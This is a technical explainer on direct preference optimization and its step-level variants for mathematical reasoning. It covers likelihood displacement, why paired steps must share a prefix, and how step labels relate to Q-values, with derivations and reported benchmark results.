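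To test their argument, Lai and colleagues compared DPO with Step-DPO, which pairs the first wrong step with a correct alternative. They measured how often each trained model gave the preferred output a higher implicit reward than the rejected one on held-out pairs. DPO did poorly, and its margin between the two rewards stayed small and stopped growing as training continued. The evaluation pairs seem to be the kind Step-DPO trains on, which would favour Step-DPO.

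Accuracy on MATH is a more neutral measure. With 5,000 training pairs for each method, the results for two Qwen2 models were:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

Step-DPO improved both models more than DPO did. The test has 5,000 problems, so the lead is 40 problems for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. The sampling error on each score is about 0.7 percentage points, which makes the result for the smaller model weak evidence. Step-DPO also used the location of the first mistake in each wrong answer, which GPT-4 or a person had identified. The comparison therefore suggests that this extra information helps, but it doesn't show how much DPO would have learned from more pairs.

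The size of the benefit varies in other comparisons. In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) used a version of Step-DPO that doesn't lower the probability of steps labelled correct within a wrong answer. Across two 7-billion-parameter models and two benchmarks, its accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below DPO's to 0.6 points above. *GPO* (2025) reports that concentrating DPO on critical steps raised scores on all seven of its measures, by 1.05 to 6.67 points.

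Such gains are hard to interpret because a step-level method can outperform DPO partly for reasons unrelated to steps. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) trains the policy towards numerical estimates of value instead of comparisons, normally with one estimate per step. In a control that used only one estimate per response, it still beat DPO.

### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

Another problem with whole-answer DPO is that training can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as that of the rejected one. Researchers can easily mistake this for a failure of DPO to find errors. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers.

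They demonstrated it with one-word replies to a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply, the opposite of what the training was meant to do.

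This follows from how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token scores highly when the two point in similar directions. DPO moves the text's vector along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the many features they share, including their negative meaning, cancel out. The remaining difference may match a third token, such as "Yes", better than "No".

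Longer answers that are nearly identical have a related problem. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) analyses pairs that differ by a single token. Suppose two solutions differ in one number and then continue with the same words. Because the prefixes are so similar, the network uses almost the same internal features to predict the next word in both. If it gives that word a probability of 0.9 in the preferred solution and 0.6 in the rejected one, training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the preferred solution and lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the rejected one. The score therefore falls overall, even though the word is correct in the preferred solution. Sibling steps might seem especially vulnerable, because they may differ only in a number or a sign.

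Similar wording turns out to be a poor predictor, however. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and found that it did not identify the pairs that caused displacement. Their own measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), did:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^-\rangle - \lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

Here $h^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and $h^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is their inner product, which is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a higher CHES score always went with a larger fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The risk to sibling steps therefore depends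 on how the model represents them, and a pair that shares few words could still be at risk.

### When a fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue that part of the fall follows from the mathematics. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

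The average implicit reward is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. On the coat tree, the average after ideal training is −0.11. The right answers have still become more likely, with an implicit reward of +0.29 each. The average is negative because the wrong answers have an implicit reward of −0.71 each.

The preferred answers must lose probability on average if they are typical of what the reference model writes. They often are, because researchers often train the reference model to imitate them first. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this training, the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. But Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models without this training, so it can't be the whole cause.

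A fall in an answer's probability can also be a correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a single DPO update raises an answer's probability when the answer truly wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards imply, and lowers it when the policy overestimates how often the answer wins. Neither argument guarantees that the lost probability will go to good answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

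### Keeping the preferred answer likely

The simplest remedy is to add an imitation term, which directly rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high probability. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer in tokens and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the new term. They sampled solutions to GSM8K problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and paired right answers with wrong ones, without labelling any steps. The accuracies after one round of training were:

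| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | 65.2% |
| DPO only | 61.8% |
| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1% |

The log-probability of the preferred answers fell under plain DPO but rose with the extra term. Imitation alone raised the probability of the rejected answers almost as much as that of the preferred ones. Repeating the procedure with new answers raised accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds.

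The imitation term added 11.3 points to DPO, far more than Step-DPO's lead over DPO in Lai and colleagues' experiment. The models and tests differed, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, this result weakens the case that DPO does badly at reasoning mainly because it lacks step labels. The term has since become a standard option, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for it in TRL, a library for training language models.

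Choosing better pairs sometimes works better than adding the imitation term. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an imitation term prevented the drop, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores led to a higher refusal rate. Most of these pairs contrasted responses that differed in kind, such as a refusal and an answer that complied.

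Step labels may offer another remedy. In *PIPA*, Wang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of correct answers fell under DPO but rose under their step-level version. They suggest that wrong answers contain correct steps similar to those in right answers, so pushing down the wrong answers also pushes down the right ones. This fits the argument about correct early steps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Exempting any part of a wrong answer from the update weakens the downward push, so a control that exempted randomly chosen steps would be needed to show whether the labels mattered. The rise in implicit reward also brought little or no gain in accuracy.

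## Why must the two steps in a pair follow the same prefix?

Every prefix has its own constant, the partition function, which the DPO loss leaves out. If both steps in a pair follow the same prefix, the constant is the same for both and cancels. If they follow different prefixes, the constants differ and don't cancel, and training can make the policy favour a worse step over a better one without the software reporting an error.

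### From the penalised objective to the loss

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues began with the objective of the two-stage method. For one question $x$, the reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy that maximises this sum also minimises the sum divided by $-\beta$:

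$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The two sides are equal because $r/\beta$ is the log of $e^{r/\beta}$, and subtracting one log from another is the same as dividing inside the log.

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. A KL divergence compares two probability distributions, however, and the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total fixes this. The total is the partition function $Z(x)$, and the result is a new policy, $\pi^*$:

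$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimise is now

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reference model and the reward but not on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which minimises the KL divergence. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

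In the coat problem, the original policy answers correctly 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$, the partition function is $0.6e + 0.4 = 2.03$. The optimal policy answers correctly with probability $0.6e/2.03$, or 80%. The log of 2.03 is 0.71, which is the highest penalised reward any policy can achieve on this question. In general, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the value $V^*(x)$ that appeared in the formula for token rewards.

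For a real model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. DPO avoids the need to. Taking logs in the definition of $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both responses answer the same question, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

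$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The logistic function of this difference is the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, DPO replaces it with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative log of that probability.

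Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for a ranking of several responses to one prompt. Later variants still depend on it. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives each token its own weight in the loss, but $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses continue the same prompt.

### What the missing constant means

Suppose a marker adds ten points to every response to one question. The comparisons between those responses stay the same. The optimal policy doesn't change either, because the extra factor of $e^{10/\beta}$ appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction that defines $\pi^*$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any amount that depends only on $x$. Comparisons between responses to one question therefore can't show how high the rewards are overall, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on that.

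*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a group of reward functions differ only by amounts that depend on the prompt $x$ (here, the prefix), exactly one of them has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the implicit reward that DPO learns, and its normalising term $Z(x)$ equals 1 for every $x$. In effect, implicit rewards have a different zero point for every prefix, so they can rank two steps only if both follow the same prefix.

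### The Step-DPO loss

The derivation doesn't require $x$ to be a bare question or $y$ to be a whole response. We can replace $x$ with a prefix $s$, and $y$ with a next step $a$. This gives the Step-DPO loss of Lai and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right)$$

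Here $a_w$ is the correct step and $a_l$ is the wrong one. The loss is ordinary DPO with the earlier steps moved into the prompt. The constant is now $\beta\log Z(s)$, which cancels only if both steps follow the same $s$.

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loss to sibling steps from a search tree. A theorem about step-level DPO in *GPO* also assumes that the reference model generated both continuations from the same prefix. Even the first DPO experiment compared continuations of unfinished text. Rafailov and colleagues took the first two to eight tokens of each of 25,000 film reviews, sampled four continuations of each opening, and used all six possible pairs.

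Moving the earlier steps into the prompt also treats each step as a complete response, even though the solution continues after it. This limits what "better" can mean.

### A pair from two different prefixes

This example has a hard prefix and an easy one, each with two possible next steps. The reference model gives every step a probability of one half, $\beta$ is 1, and the rewards are invented.

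| Prefix | Step | Reward | Log-ratio at the optimum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | H1 | 2 | +0.57 | 0.88 |
| Hard | H2 | 0 | −1.43 | 0.12 |
| Easy | E1 | 5 | +0.38 | 0.73 |
| Easy | E2 | 4 | −0.62 | 0.27 |

For the hard prefix, $Z = \tfrac12(e^2+e^0) = 4.19$ and $\log Z = 1.43$. For the easy prefix, $Z = \tfrac12(e^5+e^4) = 101.5$ and $\log Z = 4.62$. Each step's log-ratio is its reward minus its prefix's $\log Z$.

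Suppose someone pairs E2 with H1. E2's reward is higher by 2, so it wins 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. But at the optimum, E2's log-ratio is 1.19 lower than H1's, so the DPO formula gives E2 only a 23% chance of winning. Training on this pair therefore moves the policy away from the optimum by making E2 more likely and H1 less likely, even though E2 is the worse step after the easy prefix and H1 is the better step after the hard one.

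The error can be large. Suppose each prefix has its own parameters and training starts from even odds. Gradient descent on this comparison alone moves the probability of E2 to 0.75, when the optimal value is 0.27, and that of H1 to 0.10, when the optimal value is 0.88. Adding sibling pairs reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If a third of the data compares E1 with E2, a third H1 with H2, and a third E2 with H1, the loss is lowest when E2 has a probability of 0.51 and H1 has 0.77, so the policy still slightly prefers the worse step after the easy prefix. Without the mismatched comparisons, the loss would be lowest at the optimal probabilities.

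The correct probability for a mismatched pair includes both constants. If $a_w$ follows the prefix $s_w$ and $a_l$ follows $s_l$, it is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_w\mid s_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_l\mid s_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s_l)} + \beta\log Z(s_w) - \beta\log Z(s_l)\right)$$

In the example, the last two terms add 3.19 to −1.19 and restore the true difference of 2. Using this formula would require estimating the constants. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in training on single responses, where no second response cancels the constant. It trains a value function to estimate the constant.

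The size of the error depends on how much the policy's expected reward differs between the two prefixes. Prefixes ending in "A quarter of 40 is 10, so the reduced price is 30" and "A quarter off 40 leaves 30" probably have almost the same expected reward, so pairing a step from one with a step from the other may do little harm. The difference can be much larger when only one prefix contains a mistake.

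### Why whole answers can take different routes

Two whole answers to the same question soon have different prefixes, yet DPO can compare them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues explain why in *From r to Q*. Their formula for token rewards also applies to steps, so at the optimum the implicit reward of a step is its reward plus the change in $V^*$. Consider adding this up over a solution with $T$ steps, where step $a_t$ leads from prefix $s_t$ to prefix $s_{t+1}$. The value of each intermediate prefix appears twice, with a plus sign for the step that leads to it and a minus sign for the step that follows it. These values cancel, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum, and only the values at the two ends remain:

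$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

The value of a finished solution, $V^*(s_T)$, is zero because no more reward can follow. The total reward is therefore the total implicit reward plus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the starting state. This value is the same quantity as $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the first derivation, and it cancels between two solutions only if they start from the same state. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, provided the comparisons "start at the same state and end at a terminal state". The two solutions can have different numbers of steps.

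The coat tree shows both the rule and what happens when we break it. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal values are 0.709 for the question, 0.865 after the correct step A, and 0.416 after the mistake B. The right answer that goes through A and A1 has an implicit reward of

$$(0.865 - 0.709) + (1 - 0.865) = 0.291$$

The wrong answer that goes through B and B2 has an implicit reward of

$$(0.416 - 0.709) + (0 - 0.416) = -0.709$$

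The difference is exactly 1, which is also the difference between the two answers' rewards. The values after A and B cancel, even though the answers passed through different prefixes.

Now suppose we compare only the last steps, A1 and B2. Their implicit rewards are 0.135 and −0.416, a difference of 0.551. The true difference in reward is still 1, and the remaining 0.449 is the gap between the values after A and after B. The order is right this time, but training would try to widen the difference to 1. This would give A1 too much credit and B2 too much blame, because part of the difference came from the previous step.

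These errors don't average out when the preferred steps come from right answers and the rejected steps from wrong ones. Late steps in right answers usually follow better prefixes, so the difference between the two omitted constants tends to have the same sign from pair to pair.

For the intermediate values to cancel, each action must also lead to one definite next state. This is true of written solutions, where each step is appended to the text, but an agent may receive one of several replies from a website or a person. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the partition function can't cancel over several turns because it depends on the current state. That claim is too strong, because the intermediate values telescope if both attempts have the same start and the environment always reacts in the same way.

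It does hold when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose an agent's action leads to a state worth 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The implicit reward for the action is based on the average, 0.5, but a lucky attempt continues from 0.8 and an unlucky one from 0.2. This leaves an error of 0.3 in each attempt, in opposite directions. To address this, Shi and colleagues change the penalty so that the constant is the same in every state.

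### Answers that share an opening

If two whole answers begin with the same words, DPO already compares only what comes after those words. Let $p$ be the shared opening and $u_w$ and $u_l$ the remainders of the two answers. The log-probability of the preferred answer is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = \log\pi_\theta(p\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(u_w\mid x,p)$$

The rejected answer has the same first term, and the reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way. The loss subtracts one answer's log-ratio from the other's, so the terms for $p$ cancel. This leaves the DPO loss for $u_w$ and $u_l$ with $x$ and $p$ together as the prompt. If both answers stop one step after $p$, this is the Step-DPO loss. The loss is therefore the same whether the shared steps are in the prompt or at the start of both responses.

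*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang et al.) shows that the gradient from the shared prefix also cancels. In its example, both answers begin "5+4=9 and 9+2=", but one ends with 11 and the other with 15, so the loss acts only on the final number. The probability of the opening may still change during training, because the same network weights produce all the tokens.

They consider this a drawback, since a good opening gets no direct training. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, the shared opening made up 28% of the length of answers from their search trees. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on whole paths instead of sibling steps lowered accuracy by 4.6% in relative terms, or about 1.5 percentage points if accuracy was near the 32% they report for the step-level method. The result comes from one dataset, and the step-level method also had comparisons at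 every branch of the tree, so cancellation may not be the main cause. Cancellation is useful when the opening is already correct and only the next step needs to change. If the opening also needs training, its steps need siblings of their own.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, masks the shared opening so that its tokens don't count towards the loss. In ordinary DPO this changes nothing beyond rounding, because the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, and the shared tokens cancel. The same is true of the report's variant for noisy labels, which uses the same difference.

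Masking the shared prefix matters when its contributions to the loss don't cancel. For example, the imitation term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO trains the model on every token of the preferred answer, including the prefix. Some losses average log-probabilities over the tokens of each response instead of adding them. If the responses have 40 and 50 tokens, each prefix token has a weight of 1/40 in one and 1/50 in the other, so the prefix no longer cancels.

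### Why the code accepts mismatched pairs

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published for the loss takes the log-probabilities of a batch of responses under the policy and the reference model, the value of $\beta$, and two lists of row numbers that identify the preferred and rejected response in each pair. It receives no prompts, so it can't check whether they match. If someone pairs responses to two different questions, the function still returns a loss and training continues. The loss may even fall steadily, because the policy can fit the comparisons without approaching the optimal policy.

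The usual data preparation doesn't enforce a shared prompt either. According to *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024), typical implementations store each pair as two full sequences, each with its own copy of the prompt. The paper's faster method removes this duplication, so it does need both responses to share a prompt.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, deliberately pair text from different prefixes. They split two responses to an instruction into sentences and use GPT-4 to score each sentence for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then pair the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one and apply a weighted DPO loss to each pair. This can pair a sentence from the end of one response with one from the beginning of the other. Each sentence's probability depends on the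 text before it, so the constants generally differ.

They justify this by proving that each token can have its own $\beta$, and by treating the comparison of two sentences as a comparison of whole responses in which $\beta$ is zero everywhere else. But the other tokens still affect the comparison when their $\beta$ is set to zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best token. For any worse token, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ falls without limit, and $\beta$ times this log ratio approaches the token's advantage, which is negative. The argument therefore works only if every omitted token in both responses was already the best choice.

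The method still did slightly better than DPO in their experiments. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions with a GPT-4 model as judge, the win rates were:

| Model | Before | DPO | 2D-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 25.1% | 29.4% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

The 95% intervals extend about two points either way, so the lead over DPO could be due to chance. If it is real, it could come from the sentence scores, which DPO didn't use. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with the same scores and matching prefixes, so the experiment can't show how much the mismatch hurt performance. The derivation guarantees that the optimal policy has the lowest DPO loss, given enough sibling pairs, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a sufficiently flexible policy. Mismatched pairs can evidently still train a useful model, but they lack this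 guarantee, and the policy with the lowest loss can be one that prefers the worse step.

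## What must "this step is better" mean for the loss to be right?

When two steps follow the same prefix, the prefix's constant cancels. But a step rarely ends a solution, so the two steps usually lead to two longer prefixes, and the policy may do better from one than from the other. The Step-DPO loss is correct if "better" means a higher expected reward from this point to the end of the solution, but not if it describes only the step itself.

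### What the loss compares

Suppose the policy is at prefix $s$ and writes step $a$. It earns any immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and continues from the longer prefix $s'$. If it continues optimally, the total it can expect, after subtracting later penalties, is the optimal Q-value:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$$

In the choice of a single step, $Q^*$ has the role that the reward had in the choice of a whole response. The optimal policy therefore has the same form as before:

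$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad \beta\log Z(s) = V^*(s)$$

Taking logs gives the formula that Rafailov and colleagues found for tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Now subtract this expression for the losing step $a_l$ from the one for the winning step $a_w$. $V^*(s)$ cancels because both steps start from $s$. The values of the new prefixes, $s_w$ and $s_l$, remain:

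$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)} = r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l) + V^*(s_w) - V^*(s_l)$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the two Q-values. The Step-DPO loss uses the logistic function of the left-hand side as the probability that $a_w$ wins. The loss is therefore exact if the labels compare Q-values and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

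For example, suppose two steps have the same immediate reward but lead to prefixes with optimal values of 0.8 and 0.3. The reference model gives each step a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. A judge who compares Q-values prefers the first step 62% of the time, and training on those labels gives it a probability of 0.62, which is optimal. A judge who compares immediate rewards has no preference, so training leaves both probabilities at one half. If the second step's immediate reward were 0.2 higher than the first's, this judge would prefer the second step 55% of the time, and training would make it more likely even though it is the worse step.

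The distinction doesn't arise for whole answers, because nothing follows them. It matters a great deal in mathematics, where often only the final answer earns a reward, so every earlier step has an immediate reward of zero. Counting a step's correctness as its immediate reward wouldn't solve the problem. On the coat tree, "10% of 40 is 4" and step A are both correct, yet they lead to values of 0.4 and 0.8. Lai and colleagues label steps as right or wrong, which suits the loss only to the extent that correct steps lead to better results.

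### Values from rollouts

The derivation requires the value of a step under the optimal policy, but rollouts estimate the expected reward when the *current* policy finishes the solution from that step.

When the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, and the reference model writes the rollouts, there is an exact conversion. If a fraction $p$ of completions from a prefix succeed, the definition of $Z$ gives

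$$V^* = \beta\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

This rises with $p$, so rollouts put sibling steps in the right order, apart from sampling noise. They get the size of the gap wrong. On the coat tree, steps A and B have success rates of 0.8 and 0.3:

| | Value after A | Value after B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Optimal, $\beta = 1$ | 0.865 | 0.416 | 0.449 |
| Optimal, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.978 | 0.880 | 0.098 |

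With a weak penalty, the optimal policy recovers from B almost every time, so starting with B is only slightly worse than starting with A. The reference model writes A 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would write it 80% of the time, but a policy fitted to the rollout gap would write it 99.6% of the time.

Rollouts are still useful despite the exaggeration. If a policy shifts towards steps with higher rollout values at every prefix, it will do at least as well as the policy that generated the rollouts, which is known as policy improvement in reinforcement learning. The new policy then needs new rollouts because its chances of success have changed. Using a different model to generate the rollouts can also change the order of two steps, since that model may continue well from one and badly from the other.

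Many pipelines then discard the size of the gap by always marking the step with the higher estimate as the winner, so a pair with values of 0.8 and 0.3 gets the same label as one with 0.8 and 0.79. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how often each side wins. If one side always wins, the loss keeps falling as the policy's preference for it grows, so no finite preference is optimal. In practice, the strength of the preference depends on the learning rate, the length of training and what the policy learns from other pairs. A softer label would avoid this. If $q$ is the logistic function of the Q-value gap, weighting the loss for one order by $q$ and for the reverse order by $1-q$ puts the minimum at the correct gap.

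### Adding the value difference as a margin

In SPPD, Yi and colleagues put the value difference into the loss. Write $h$ for the difference between the two steps' log-ratios. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPD}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta h - \lambda\big[V(s_w) - V(s_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight. The term in square brackets acts as a margin, an amount by which the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's before the loss falls below its usual starting point.

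The lemma from which they derive this loss has a sign error. It gives the immediate reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. Their own proof begins with two correct equations:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s'), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V^*(s)$$

Eliminating $Q^*$ gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + V^*(s) - V^*(s')$, whereas the printed lemma has the two value terms swapped. A loss derived from that lemma would add the value difference. The printed loss correctly subtracts it, so the mistake is confined to the lemma.

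The loss with $\lambda = 1$ is exact only for labels that compare *immediate* rewards. Yi and colleagues assume such labels in their derivation, but the labels in their data compare values. They score every step with a PRM, keep pairs of siblings whose scores differ by more than 0.5, and label the higher-scoring step the winner. They also use these scores as estimates of $V^*$ in the margin, so the loss counts the difference in value twice. In the example with values of 0.8 and 0.3, the target is $\beta h = 0.5$ if the labels follow the Q-values. Adding the margin moves the target to 1.0, which would raise the probability of the better step from 0.62 to 0.73.

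Yi and colleagues justify the adjustable weight with a result from reward shaping, which says that adding the change in some function of the state to every reward leaves the optimal policy the same. This works for whole solutions because the added terms telescope. A comparison of two single steps ends before the solutions do, so the terms for the new prefixes don't cancel. The weight therefore determines what the labels must mean, from Q-values at $\lambda = 0$ to immediate rewards at $\lambda = 1$. Yi and colleagues describe ordinary Step-DPO as setting all values to zero, but it is also the correct loss for labels that include the values.

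A better practical argument for the margin is that it restores information that all-or-nothing labels discard. One of the paper's pairs comes from the problem 64² − 36². The winning step, scored 0.934, works out that the sum is 100 and the difference 28. The losing step, scored 0.258, multiplies them and gets 1,400 instead of 2,800. With $\lambda = 1$, the margin of 0.676 raises the initial loss from 0.693 to 1.087 and makes the first update about a third stronger. A pair with a smaller gap gets a weaker first update.

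Yi and colleagues compared three versions on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Model | Test | No margin | Fixed margin | Value margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 69.6% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.2% | 83.5% | 84.8% |

The value margin scored highest in every row. On MATH500, it beat no margin by about seven problems for Qwen and twelve for Llama, but the sampling error on each score is about two percentage points (ten problems). Yi and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ from five values, while the version without a margin had no such adjustment. The margin probably helps a little, but we can't tell from these results whether it does so by correcting for value or by weighting clear-cut pairs more heavily. A test with shuffled margins,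 or with weights in place of margins, would help separate the two.

They also prove that their loss is equivalent to a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy learns from its own fresh samples. The proof defines the reward of a solution as a ratio between reference and policy probabilities, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The theorem therefore doesn't show that minimising the loss maximises accuracy. They acknowledge that the PRM also stays fixed while the policy changes, so its scores may become less accurate.

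### Comparing advantages instead

With this loss, advantages can be compared across prefixes but Q-values can't, because a poor step from an easy prefix can have a higher Q-value than an excellent step from a hard one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on the assumption that judges compare advantages.

The assumption comes from the regret model of preferences. The regret of a step is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, or how much worse the step is than acting optimally from the same state. It is the negative of the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$. For a segment, a run of consecutive steps, the regrets add up. The probability that a judge prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$ is

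$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} A^*(s,a) - \sum_{\sigma^-} A^*(s,a)\Big)$$

(The $\sigma$ outside the brackets is still the logistic function, and this version omits discounting, which gives later steps less weight.) With a KL penalty, $A^*$ equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting the trainable policy gives a loss that contains only log-ratios:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \sum_{\sigma^-}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big)$$

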